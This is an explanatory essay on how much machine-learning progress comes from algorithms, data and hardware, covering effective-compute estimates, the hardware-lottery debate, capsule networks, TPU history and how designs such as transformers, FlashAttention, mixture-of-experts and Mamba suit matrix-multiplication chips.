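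At the frontier, compute grew far more than efficiency did. Hernandez and Brown multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in the largest training runs by the 25-fold gain in efficiency up to 2018, and estimated that effective compute had risen 7.5 million times. Of those roughly 23 doublings, 18 came from compute and fewer than 5 from algorithms. However, Hernandez and Brown credit better hardware with only three of the 18, assuming chips improved at the pace of Moore's law, and attribute the rest to spending and parallel use of chips. The hardware share would be larger if chips had improved faster than that. They were unsure whether hardware or algorithms had contributed more.

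Hernandez and Brown's main reply to the objection is that a fixed threshold also misses the largest algorithmic gains. Nobody can measure how much compute the methods of 2011 would have needed to match AlexNet, since nobody scaled them up that far. As an example, they suggest that a scaled-up DQN, the DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games, might have needed a thousand times as much compute as AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, to play Go equally well. If so, 44 is an underestimate, because the count begins only after somebody has found a method that works. The argument is plausible, but the thousandfold figure is a guess, since nobody has run the experiment.

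There is firmer evidence that the result does not depend on an easy target. The compute needed to reach ResNet-50's accuracy, a much harder threshold, fell tenfold in about four years, or by half every 17 months. In English-to-French translation, the Transformer matched a system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute.

### Language models at equal compute

Researchers can also hold training compute fixed and compare the results. Epoch AI did this with two OpenAI models, GPT-3 from 2020 and gpt-oss-20b from 2025, which took about the same compute to train. The newer model does substantially better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

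Epoch AI converted the difference in scores into compute using the trend among OpenAI's other models, excluding those trained to reason step by step. From that trend, it estimated how much more compute a model of the older kind would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b. By this estimate, the training compute needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of two to five each year, or by a factor of 32 to about 3,000 over five years. The comparison covers only training. Because gpt-oss-20b writes out its reasoning before it answers, it may use more arithmetic on each question than GPT-3 did.

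Anson Ho, who wrote the newsletter, guesses that the true rate, including the later stages of training, is about ten times a year, with an 80 per cent chance that it lies between 2 and 50. Ho and colleagues' earlier statistical estimate, a halving about every eight months, falls near the bottom of that range. The range is wide because few models have both a known training compute and scores on the same tests. Published estimates run from 1.1 to 300 times a year, but almost all imply a substantial fall.

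From late 2024, developers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers, to train language models to work through a problem before replying. In 2025, Ho and Arden Berg estimated that this improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in compute for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes the change as an improvement as big as the Transformer, at least on some benchmarks.

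*METR Time Horizons* argues that capabilities depend less on compute than people had believed, because progress sped up in 2024 and 2025 while companies' compute grew no faster than before. This overstates the case. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a one-off jump with reasoning models and then a trend two to three times faster, but notes that developers also began to use much more inference compute in the same few months. A model that reasons for thousands of tokens before it answers does a great deal of arithmetic that a count of training compute leaves out.

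### Better data under the name of algorithms

In most of these estimates, "algorithmic progress" means all progress not explained by compute. The machine-learning researcher Beren Millidge argues that the name is misleading because most of this remainder comes from data. Millidge would divide progress into compute, algorithms and data, and thinks the largest recent algorithmic advance was reinforcement learning, which depends heavily on its datasets.

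Millidge's main example is a pair of open models, Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 and Alibaba's Qwen3 from 2025. Their designs are almost identical, yet Qwen3 performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages with little filtering, while Qwen3 was trained on large amounts of mathematics, code and exam-style questions that other models had generated for the purpose. Llama 2 probably retains more information from obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests for that. Millidge compares the difference between the models to the Flynn effect, the rise in human IQ scores over the twentieth century, and to the difference between a child raised in a jungle and one whose parents have drilled it for an exam since birth.

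Spending on training data also suggests that data drove the progress. Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply it, each take in around a billion dollars a year, much of it from AI developers who pay for doctors and other experts to write questions and worked answers.

Ho finds the argument fairly persuasive for a different reason. GPT-2, from 2019, and DeepSeek-V3, from the end of 2024, are almost six years apart. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, the gain between them would be about a millionfold, which is hard to explain by design changes alone. Better data could explain some of the rest.

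The Qwen3 example is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Millidge acknowledges, its dataset is bigger as well as better. Training a model of the same size on more tokens takes more compute, so some of the improvement comes from compute. Data written to resemble the tests can also raise scores more than it raises ability. Millidge proposes a cleaner test, which would train a 2022 design and a 2025 design on data from each year with the same compute, and expects the data to matter more than the design. Patel and Han's experiment is a similar test.

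If Millidge is right, different people deserve credit for the progress, and forecasts based on clever new designs are less reliable. None of that credit shifts directly to chips, because the improvement still comes from something other than faster arithmetic. Millidge also sees signs that algorithms in the narrow sense have begun to matter more again, such as DeepSeek's more compact form of attention and a new training method called Muon.

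### What it costs to find an algorithm

Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which require chips. Hernandez and Brown counted only the final training run of each network. EfficientNet's design came from an automated search over many candidates, and the factor of 44 excludes the compute for that search. If finding a method takes enough arithmetic, some of the credit for the method should go to the hardware.

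Barnett tried to measure this by listing 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and adding up the operations in the experiments that each original paper reported. Excluding innovations that needed negligible compute, he found that the compute behind a new innovation grew by a factor of 2.53 a year. The throughput of the hardware that researchers used grew by a factor of 2.14 a year. Both grew much faster than the amount of compute a dollar could buy, which rose by a factor of 1.3 a year, so researchers were spending more money as well as getting more compute per dollar.

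Barnett nevertheless concludes that a shortage of compute would not have stopped most of this work. About half of the innovations could have been developed with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, and about half on hardware no more powerful than eight H100s. Nine of the 36 took hardly any operations to develop, because they do the same calculation more efficiently and can be checked without training a whole model. Some of these still need a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a method for spreading a model over many chips, took negligible compute to develop but ran on hardware capable of 50,000 trillion FLOP/s.

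Eight H100s is a small amount of hardware today, but it equals thousands of gaming cards from 2012, so Barnett's limit does not test whether people could have found the same ideas on old chips. Barnett puts all the experiments in the original Transformer paper at 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 80 times AlexNet's training compute. AlexNet's two cards would have needed roughly 13 to 16 months to run them. Twenty such cards might have taken six or seven weeks, if memory and communication had allowed it. That would have been slow and expensive but feasible, which suggests that the Transformer depended on a new idea at least as much as on faster chips.

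Barnett's totals are too low because papers rarely report failed experiments. The totals also leave out closed companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which run the largest experiments, and much of the later work needed to show that an idea still helps in a big model. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would probably have used it more carefully. The evidence suggests that many useful ideas took little compute to try, but gives little indication of how many compute-heavy failures came before them.

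### The acceleration at Anthropic

The strongest recent evidence for this view comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, which spent eleven weeks in 2026 examining research at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI's help with the research accounted for about 80 per cent of it.

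The main public evidence is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. On this index, Anthropic's progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but that the unreleased models rule this out. Readers have to take much of the case on trust, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

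METR's finding is about a change in the speed of progress. Training compute kept growing and presumably contributed as it had before. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, measures capability by effective compute. If training compute grows at its old rate and overall progress doubles in speed, the gains from better methods must grow more than twice as fast as before. Cotra suggests 2.5 to 3 times. That range holds if better methods already supplied between half and two-thirds of the earlier progress.

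Cotra then accounts for experiments. If researchers' labour and the compute for experiments matter equally, and only labour speeds up, then labour has to speed up by the square of the gain. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra takes the gain as two- to threefold, so researchers would have to work four to nine times faster.

Researchers disagree about whether only labour sped up. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers had become faster would have a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. Accounting for this extra compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50 per cent, but Tadepalli infers it from the incentive, so the result depends on that inference. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, instead assumes that labour grew faster and compute did not, and takes the doubling as evidence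 against the view that a shortage of compute for experiments tightly limits progress. Davidson still thinks such a shortage could slow progress later, particularly if some of the best methods show their benefits only in larger training runs.

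## The case that hardware and algorithms cannot be separated

Estimates of algorithmic progress usually count operations, regardless of how fast a chip can do them. But developers pay for time on a chip, and chips do some operations much faster than others. Suppose a new design needs half as many operations as the standard one but reaches only 5 per cent utilisation, compared with 40 per cent for the standard one. It takes four times as long to train, so its inventor will probably abandon it, and it will never appear in a count of algorithmic progress. People who think hardware and algorithms cannot be separated argue that this happens all the time. If so, some of the progress credited to algorithms is due to how well they suited the chips.

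### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. To succeed, an idea needs many things at once, including a chip that runs it quickly and a convenient language to write it in. Lacking any one of them can be enough to make it fail, so failure is poor evidence that an idea was bad.

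Hooker's main example is the long delay before neural networks succeeded. For decades, general-purpose processors improved so quickly that a specialised chip was a bad investment, because the next ordinary processor would soon overtake it. A new chip takes two or three years to develop and typically costs 30 to 80 million dollars. Machine-learning researchers had no influence over which chips were built, so they took the hardware as given. But general-purpose processors were badly suited to matrix multiplication, since they execute instructions largely in sequence and move all their data through one channel to memory.

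Some companies built specialised machines in the 1980s and 1990s, but most of these suited programs in LISP and Prolog, the languages of symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit rules. The few chips made for neural networks had no consumer market to pay for a second version. Video games eventually created a market for chips that do arithmetic in parallel, and Hooker calls the later use of graphics cards for neural networks a fluke.

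This account fits the early experiments with graphics cards, but it explains only part of the delay, because AlexNet also needed new methods and more data.

Hooker also argues that as ordinary processors have improved more slowly, chipmakers have turned to specialised chips. These pay off only if they stay in use for more than about three years, so companies build them for networks that already make money. Each new generation widens the gap between standard and unusual networks. Nvidia's tensor cores, for example, speed up only programs made of matrix multiplications. Before Nvidia added them, unusual networks ran on the same arithmetic units as standard ones.

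### Capsule networks

Hooker's modern example comes from *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019) by Barham and Isard, who ran into the problem while working on capsule networks. A capsule is a group of neurons that outputs a vector (a list of numbers) instead of a single number. The vector's length represents the probability that an object or part is in the image, and its direction represents properties such as position and angle. Each capsule multiplies its vector by small matrices to produce "votes" for the larger objects it might belong to. A procedure called routing then gives more weight to votes that agree.

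These calculations fit a large matrix unit poorly. *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network* (Gu, Tresp and Hu, 2021) gives the dimensions of the original design for small images of digits. The first capsule layer has 1,152 capsules, each with its own 8 × 160 matrix. One matrix would occupy 1,280 of the 65,536 cells in the first TPU's grid, or about 2 per cent.

Barham and Isard put much of the blame on software. Machine-learning libraries rely on kernels, routines that engineers tune by hand for one operation on one kind of chip. There were excellent kernels for convolution but none for capsules. The blogger acolyer (2019) describes their attempts to get around this in a summary also titled *Machine learning systems are stuck in a rut*. A compiler can generate a new kernel automatically, but in one trial its version of an ordinary convolution was still eight times too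 slow after an hour's search. Another search beat a hand-tuned kernel after about 17 minutes, though a full program may need many such kernels. The best solution was to assemble capsules from operations that the libraries already had, which meant copying and rearranging about a hundred times more data than necessary.

The same rigidity makes it hard to experiment with new low-precision number formats, because each kernel expects its numbers in a particular form. Barham and Isard's evidence therefore points to software more than chips as the obstacle, a slightly different conclusion from that of Hooker, who cites capsules as a case of chips "overly optimized for matrix multiplies". Software is cheaper to change than a chip, but few engineers will write it for a design that hardly anyone uses.

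### Moving code between chips

In *The Grand Illusion*, Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023), including Hooker, tried to measure what is lost when code moves to different hardware. They took 63 to 65 functions from each of three popular libraries, combining the most heavily used functions with a random sample of the rest. They ran the libraries' own tests on an Nvidia T4 GPU and a Google TPU. The table counts a function as failing if it failed any of its tests. The last column covers only functions that ran on both chips.

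| Library | Failed on GPU | Failed on TPU | Slower on TPU than on GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% | 96% |
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% | 100% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% | 8% |

Of the PyTorch functions that ran on both the GPU and the TPU, 81.4 per cent were more than ten times slower on the TPU. Sorting a list of numbers took 0.16 milliseconds on the GPU and 948 on the TPU, about 6,000 times longer. Convolution, which the makers of both chips had tuned carefully, slowed only from 46 to 67 milliseconds. Popular functions did not generally fare much better, and 46 per cent of PyTorch's 20 most used functions failed on the TPU. In PyTorch and TensorFlow, about a fifth of the TPU failures came from reduced precision, because BF16 rounded more coarsely than the tests allowed.

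These slowdowns probably overstate how much a real training run would slow down on a different chip. The tests were very short, so moving data to the chip and preparing the program took up much of the time. Those steps would take up a much smaller share of a run lasting days. The tests also used library versions that are now several years old.

JAX did well on the same TPU because Google had designed the two together. PyTorch's poor results were therefore due to its incomplete TPU software, not the chip. A researcher with a program in PyTorch would still have had to rewrite it or stay with Nvidia.

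### A loop around matrix multiplication

In an essay for the ACM blog *Computer Architecture Today*, Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind describe a self-reinforcing cycle between hardware and algorithms. Chips do matrix multiplication well, so researchers recast their problems as chains of matrix multiplications, which lets them use decades of work on compilers and hardware. When the resulting methods succeed, chipmakers specialise further. Other hardware stays unsupported because nobody uses it, and the lack of support keeps users away.

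Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg also give the opposing case, which draws on Sutton's argument about methods that scale. If everyone works on similar hardware, ideas compete on fairly equal terms, and every improvement to that hardware helps the whole field. On this view, deep learning won fairly. But they worry that this uniformity hides the problem, since nobody will notice the lack of a different kind of chip until an idea needs one. They would make today's accelerators more programmable instead of relying on exotic machines. They warn of a risk but do not identify a better method that matrix units have held back.

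### A weak and a strong reading

People use the phrase "hardware lottery" for two claims. The weaker one is that hardware affects which ideas researchers try and when those ideas succeed. Either an idea that had to wait for suitable chips or a measurable penalty for unusual designs would support it. Neural networks had to wait for such chips, and Barham and Isard, as well as Mince and colleagues, found such a penalty.

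On the strong reading, researchers have lost ideas that were better than the standard ones because no suitable hardware existed. Showing this requires a neglected design that beats the standard one when both have chips, software and tuning of similar quality. People still assert something close to this without such a comparison. For example, *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) attributes the Transformer's success to its fit with GPUs, and says this fit masks how inefficiently the Transformer learns. The paper proposes a rival design, but that design trains as a standard convolutional network and so also runs well on GPUs.

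Later experiments suggest that capsule networks had problems that different hardware would not have fixed. Their inventors had reported that capsule networks handled shifted, rotated or stretched digits better than convolutional networks did. Gu and colleagues found that the convolutional network in that comparison was weak. After training on undistorted digits, it recognised 66 per cent of the distorted ones, compared with 79 per cent for the capsule network. A simple convolutional network that averaged its features over the whole image reached 94 per cent, using 5.3 million parameters compared with the capsule network's 13.5 million.

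Gu and colleagues also changed the capsule design one part at a time. Removing routing raised accuracy on distorted digits from 90.1 to 93.6 per cent. Having the capsules share matrices, instead of each using its own, raised it from 80.5 to 93.6. With both changes, the calculation amounts to a convolution followed by averaging, so the changes that improved accuracy also brought the calculation closer to operations that chips already did well.

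These tests used only small images of digits, and capsules did worse on photographs. Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023) report in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* that the best capsule variant classified 60 per cent of ImageNet images correctly, against about 91 per cent for the best Transformer-based system. They trained 121 versions of the original design and found that many capsules stopped responding to any input. In one version with 16 capsules per layer, only about six were still active in the fourth layer. The error signal had faded before it reached the others, a mathematical flaw that would occur on any chip.

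A defender of capsules could reply that researchers have put far more effort into convolutional networks, and that faster experiments might have led to a better version of capsules. Mitterreiter and colleagues tested one implementation, so their results do not rule this out. Still, capsules are the best-known candidate for a lost idea, and they now look more like an ordinary failure.

### Networks that came before their chips

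The history of the matrix unit suggests that algorithms also shape hardware. In their paper on the first TPU, Jouppi and colleagues write that Google had considered special chips since 2006 but always concluded that spare capacity in its datacentres could do the work almost for free. It changed its mind in 2013, when it calculated that if each user did three minutes of voice search a day, it would have to double its datacentres, because speech recognition now ran on neural networks. Engineers had a chip in service 15 months after starting. Google therefore built its matrix unit for networks that had already proved useful.

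This reply works well for matrix units but not for the graphics cards of 2007 to 2012, which Nvidia had designed for games. It also doesn't refute the later half of the loop, because a chip built for current networks can still discourage work on future ones.

Google's later chips are harder to interpret. In *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026) report that all successors to the 2017 training chip have kept its basic design. That design was well under way by May 2016, before anyone had published the Transformer, so Google could not have tailored it to that network. Yet Transformers made up 21 per cent of Google's workload 15 months after publication and 74 per cent in 2026, while recurrent networks fell from 29 per cent in 2016 to under 0.5 per cent.

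The workload figures fit two explanations. The chips may have been flexible enough for researchers to choose the best network, or only networks suited to a fixed design may have had a chance. *TPU v4* (2023) gives a practical reason for keeping the design stable. The popular networks can change completely in the two or more years it takes to build a new machine, so chip designers have to bet on an operation that many networks share.

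Google has also built hardware for other operations when it had a commercial reason. Its training chips contain a separate unit for looking up entries in very large tables, which its advertising and search-ranking models need. The unit takes up only about 5 per cent of the chip. Operations other than matrix multiplication can therefore get their own circuits, but this example also supports Hooker's point that profitable uses come first.

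### Rival chips

If unsuitable hardware were hiding better networks, the large sums spent on alternative chips might have revealed one by now. By Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues' account, investment grew to about 3 billion dollars a year across more than 100 startups. Most accelerators either started with systolic arrays or added them later. (They design Google's chips, so they have an interest in presenting its approach as the one that won.)

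Graphcore, a British company, built a different kind of chip, which ran 8,832 parallel threads and kept its data in 900 megabytes of on-chip memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Softbank takes over AI processor designer Graphcore*. Its peak of 250 trillion FP16 FLOP/s was about four-fifths of the A100's. But Jon Peddie Research's *softbank buys graphcore* reports that the company had sales of only $2.7 million in 2022 and a pre-tax loss of $205 million. SoftBank later bought it, reportedly for $400 million, less than the roughly $700 million Graphcore had raised.

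Graphcore's failure is weak evidence against the hardware lottery. Jon Peddie Research partly blames immature software, which is the kind of obstacle Hooker describes. Most of the other startups set out to run standard networks faster or more cheaply, so they did not test whether a different kind of network would do better.

Unconventional AI comes closer to a test because it is developing a new kind of network and a new kind of chip together. *Unconventional AI debuts oscillator-based Un-0 model series* (Deutscher, 2026) describes image generators made of linked oscillators, devices that emit a signal at regular intervals. The company raised $475 million in December 2025, and *Unconventional AI buys Israeli chip startup NeuReality to speed product development* (Nellis, 2026) puts its valuation at launch at $4.5 billion, so unusual hardware can evidently still attract money. But the models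 released in June 2026 do not yet threaten the standard designs. They ran on at most 16,384 simulated oscillators, not on an oscillator chip, and had trained only on collections of very small images.

### Why the strong reading is hard to test

Hooker concedes that it is hard to tell whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. The known examples are also a biased sample. Neural networks eventually succeeded, so we know they were a good idea held back by poor hardware, but a good idea that never got suitable hardware would look the same as a bad one.

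A direct test would require building a chip for the neglected design, writing good software for it, and tuning the design as thoroughly as researchers have tuned the Transformer. That would cost far more than most research groups could raise for an unproven idea. It would be cheaper to compare designs on existing chips at equal numbers of operations instead of equal time, so that slowness alone does not count against a design. But the slow design would still take longer to train, which keeps the experiment small, and a design's advantage can grow or disappear with scale.

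The strong reading could also become impossible to refute. If a rival network fails, its supporters can blame the chip, or the software if the chip was good, as with Graphcore. A fair test requires deciding in advance how much hardware and software support is enough.

Symbolic AI may be the nearest thing to such a test. It had languages designed for it, specialised machines and most of the field's attention for decades, but it still lost to neural networks. Hooker uses it to show how tools can keep an idea popular. It also shows that well-suited tools could not keep symbolic AI dominant once a competitor had adequate hardware, although it provides no evidence about competitors that never got such hardware.

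## Whether chips decided which network designs won

If network designs won because they suited the available chips, as Hooker's "The Hardware Lottery" suggests, they should have run better on those chips than the designs they displaced. How well a design runs depends largely on how many operations it does with each number it fetches and how many of its steps must wait for earlier ones. Both can be calculated on paper for convolutional networks, transformers and the recurrent networks that transformers replaced.

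### Why convolutions suit GPUs and LSTMs do not

For example, a convolutional layer might take in 64 numbers (called channels) at each position of a 56 × 56 grid over an image and output 64 at each position. Its filters each cover 3 × 3 positions and together contain 9 × 64 × 64 = 36,864 weights. The layer uses each weight at all 3,136 positions, which takes 116 million MACs per image. In BF16 it moves only about 0.8 million bytes per image, provided a large batch of images shares the weights. Its arithmetic intensity is therefore about 288 FLOP per byte. An A100 needs 156 FLOP per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy, so this layer can run close to full speed.

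The long short-term memory network (LSTM) was the usual design for text before the transformer. It reads one token at a time and carries forward a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises what it has read. At each token, four sets of weights determine what the state keeps, what it adds and what the layer outputs. All four use the state from the previous token, so the chip cannot start on token 500 until it has finished token 499.

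The table compares one layer of each design, both with a width of 1,024, on a sequence of 1,024 tokens.

| | LSTM layer | Transformer layer |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 8.4 million | 12.6 million |
| FLOP in the forward pass | 17 billion | 30 billion |
| Matrix products that must run one after another | 1,025 | 6 |
| Typical product | 4,096 × 1,024 matrix by a vector | 4,096 × 1,024 matrix by a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix |
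| FLOP per byte for that product (BF16) | 1 | 455 |

Half of the LSTM's weights multiply the input tokens. In training, all of these tokens are available at the start, so the chip can multiply them in one large product. The other half multiply the hidden state, which takes 1,024 small products, one after another. The transformer's six products compute the queries, keys and values (the three versions of each token that attention uses), compare the tokens, combine them, project the result, and run the two parts of the feed-forward network. A longer sequence makes these products larger but does not add more of them.

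The transformer layer takes about 0.1 milliseconds at an A100's peak BF16 throughput. If the chip fetches the LSTM's recurrent weights from main memory at every step, each step takes 4.2 microseconds and the whole sequence takes 4.3 milliseconds. The LSTM layer is then about 45 times slower, even though it does little more than half the arithmetic.

Programmers can reduce this penalty by keeping the recurrent weights in the chip's own small memory, or by running many sequences side by side so that each vector becomes a matrix. Running about 190 sequences together would raise the recurrent product to 156 FLOP per byte. But the 1,024 steps would remain, and the chip would need enough memory for all 190 sequences at once.

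When trained networks generate text, both designs produce one token at a time. The LSTM's hidden state stays the same size as the text grows, while the transformer has to attend to every earlier token.

### What the transformer's inventors reported

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, acknowledged the role of hardware. It said that recurrence rules out parallel work within a training example, and that this matters most for long sequences, when memory limits how many examples fit in a batch. On one machine with eight Nvidia P100s, the base model took 12 hours to train and the big one three and a half days.

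Hardware also decided a smaller design choice, which was how attention compares two tokens. It can use a small neural network or a dot product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the results. The two methods need about the same amount of computation in theory, but Vaswani and colleagues found dot products much faster in practice because they could use highly optimised matrix-multiplication code.

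"Attention Is All You Need" also gave a reason for preferring transformers that is unrelated to chips. In an LSTM, information from the first of 1,024 tokens has to be preserved through more than a thousand updates to reach the last. In a transformer, attention connects the last token directly to the first, and this shorter path makes relationships between distant tokens easier to learn.

The original transformer was trained on P100 GPUs, which had no tensor cores, so tensor cores cannot be why the design won. The P100 did provide a great deal of ordinary parallel arithmetic.

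The transformer also seems to have learned more from each operation, judging by the paper's results for English-to-German translation. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches human ones, and higher scores are better.

| System | Main design | BLEU | Reported training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT + RL | LSTM | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| ConvS2S | Convolutional | 25.2 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer (base) | Attention | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
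| Transformer (big) | Attention | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The last column, however, is chip time multiplied by an assumed speed, not a count of operations performed. Eight P100s running for 12 hours at 9.5 trillion FP32 FLOP/s make 3.3 × 10¹⁸. The base model has about 65 million parameters, so it did only about 1 × 10¹⁸ operations by the rule of six operations per parameter per token. If an LSTM left its chips idle for much of the time, its figure would include the idle time too. The comparison with GNMT therefore can't show whether the base model learned more per operation or wasted less of the chip's capacity.

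ConvS2S is a better comparison because it also processes every position at once during training, so it should have avoided the delays caused by the LSTM's sequential processing. The base transformer still beat it by two points with about a third of the reported compute. The two systems differed in other ways, including details of training, but the result suggests that processing positions in parallel was not enough to win.

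### Designs that saved operations but not time

A depthwise convolution applies a separate 3 × 3 filter to each channel, whereas each filter in an ordinary convolution reads all the channels. A layer of 1 × 1 filters then mixes the channels. For the 64-channel layer described above, replacing the ordinary convolution with these two steps cuts the work from 116 million MACs per image to 15 million, a factor of 7.9.

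But the chip now has to pass over the image twice, and each pass does little arithmetic, with the depthwise pass doing about 4.5 FLOP per byte. On an A100, the ordinary layer takes at least 0.74 microseconds per image, limited by arithmetic, and the two-part version takes 0.80, limited by memory. Software that merges the two passes could cut that to 0.40, which is still far from a 7.9-fold saving. The time saving is larger for wide layers. With 512 channels on a 14 × 14 grid, the same method needs 8.8 times fewer operations and could take 5.6 times less time.

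This affects measurements of algorithmic progress. MobileNet, ShuffleNet and EfficientNet-b0, the three most efficient networks in Hernandez and Brown's comparison with AlexNet, all use depthwise convolutions. The comparison's 44-fold gain is in operations, so the gain in GPU time was probably smaller. MobileNet was designed for phones, where arithmetic is scarcer and saving operations matters more.

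Unstructured sparsity has a similar problem. Researchers can often set most of a trained network's weights to zero with little loss of accuracy. But if the zeros are in arbitrary places, a matrix unit still multiplies by them. To skip them, a program has to store the position of every remaining weight and usually has to run on the chip's ordinary arithmetic units. On the H100, by the Stanford figures, those units are 7.4 times slower than the tensor cores in FP16. A network would therefore have to lose about 86 per cent of its weights to match the speed of the full network on the tensor cores, before counting the time spent looking up positions.

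Nvidia responded by supporting one pattern of zeros, two-in-four sparsity, in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. The chip stores the other two, with two bits each to mark their positions, and selects the matching inputs as it multiplies. Four BF16 weights shrink from 64 bits to 36, and the peak throughput of the tensor cores doubles. Stanford's slides list this support on the A100, H100 and B100. The gain is limited to a factor of two, and researchers have to prune the network to fit the pattern, usually with further training to recover accuracy. A network with scattered zeros making up 90 per cent of its weights needs only a fifth as many operations as one pruned to the two-in-four pattern, yet it may run no faster than the unpruned network.

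### Fitting attention to scarce memory bandwidth

Standard attention compares every token with every other, so its table of scores grows with the square of the sequence length. For 8,192 tokens, one attention head (one of several sets of comparisons that run in parallel) produces 67 million scores, or 134 million bytes in BF16. A simple program writes the scores to memory, reads them back to turn them into weights, writes the weights, and reads those back to combine the tokens. On an A100, these reads and writes take about 270 microseconds, while the arithmetic takes 55 microseconds.

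FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, avoids this traffic by cutting the calculation into tiles. It loads a block of queries and a block of keys and values into on-chip memory, computes their scores, adds their contribution to the output and discards the scores. Attention divides each token's weights by their total, which is not available until the last tile, so FlashAttention keeps a running total and maximum and rescales the partial output as each tile arrives. The result is the same apart from rounding. FlashAttention computes the scores again in the backward pass, so it does more operations than the simple program, but it takes less time, the reverse of what happened with depthwise convolutions.

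Tiling solves the problem for training but does little for generation. When a transformer generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a key-value cache and rereads them for each new token. In the original design, every query head has its own keys and values, so each byte read supports about one operation. Grouped-query attention lets several query heads share one set. The large open Nvidia model described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) has 64 query heads sharing two sets, which makes the cache 32 times smaller and raises the arithmetic intensity from about 1 to about 32 FLOP per byte.

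DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open models, instead used multi-head latent attention, which stores one short compressed vector per token. An appendix to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) shows that one of the company's models runs the same layer in two ways. For training and for reading the prompt, it expands the compressed vector into separate keys and values for each head. For generation, all the heads work on the compressed vector directly. This takes more arithmetic per comparison but reads far fewer bytes, which helps because memory is the limit during generation.

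### Experts as large blocks of sparsity

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces one large feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Like pruning, this skips most of the weights, but it skips whole matrices, so the remaining work is ordinary matrix multiplication.

The saving depends on having enough tokens. In BF16, an expert's arithmetic intensity roughly equals the number of tokens it receives, so an A100 would need about 156 tokens per expert to keep its arithmetic units fully used. Nemotron 3 Ultra uses 22 of its 512 experts for each token, so it needs a batch of about 3,600 tokens if the router spreads them evenly. Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses 16 of 896 and would need about 8,700. Training and busy data centres can supply batches this large, but such models are inefficient when serving a single user.

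The router rarely spreads tokens evenly among experts on its own. When the experts are on different chips, the chips whose experts receive fewer tokens sit idle until the busiest chip finishes. Kimi (2026) describes a training method that gives every chip the same amount of expert work, and recommends running the model on 64 or more closely connected chips. Nvidia shortened each token's list of numbers from 8,192 to 2,048 before sending it to Nemotron's experts, so only a quarter as much data has to be moved.

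Designers also had a reason unrelated to the chip for using experts. A model with more parameters can store more information, and adding experts adds parameters without adding operations per token. These models skip whole experts instead of individual weights because of the hardware.

### Recurrence recast as matrix multiplication

Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, brought recurrence back in a restricted form. In simplified notation, its state h changes with each input x according to

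hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜxₜ, with output yₜ = cₜ · hₜ,

where a, b and c depend on the current token. The new state is a linear function of the old one, unlike in an LSTM. This lets a chip merge neighbouring steps, because multiplying by a₁ and then by a₂ is the same as multiplying once by a₁a₂. It can merge the steps in pairs, then in pairs of pairs, and so on, which takes about 10 rounds for 1,024 tokens.

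In *ParaRNN*, a study from Apple, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) say that this linearity was a necessity rather than a choice. It limits what the network can compute. In their tests, a single layer of Mamba-2, the later version of Mamba, did no better than chance at deciding whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones, while single-layer versions of older recurrent networks solved the task perfectly.

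The first Mamba still ran mostly outside the tensor cores, because merging steps is not matrix multiplication. For Mamba-2, in 2024, Dao and Gu wrote out the recurrence in full:

yₜ = Σₛ (cₜ · bₛ) × (aₜ × aₜ₋₁ × … × aₛ₊₁) × xₛ, for all s up to t.

The products cₜ · bₛ form a table that compares every token with every earlier one, much like attention scores, and the a terms reduce the weight of older tokens. Filling in the whole table would take as much computation as attention, so Mamba-2 splits the sequence into chunks, such as eight chunks of 128 tokens for a 1,024-token sequence. It uses matrix products within each chunk and passes only the state from one chunk to the next.

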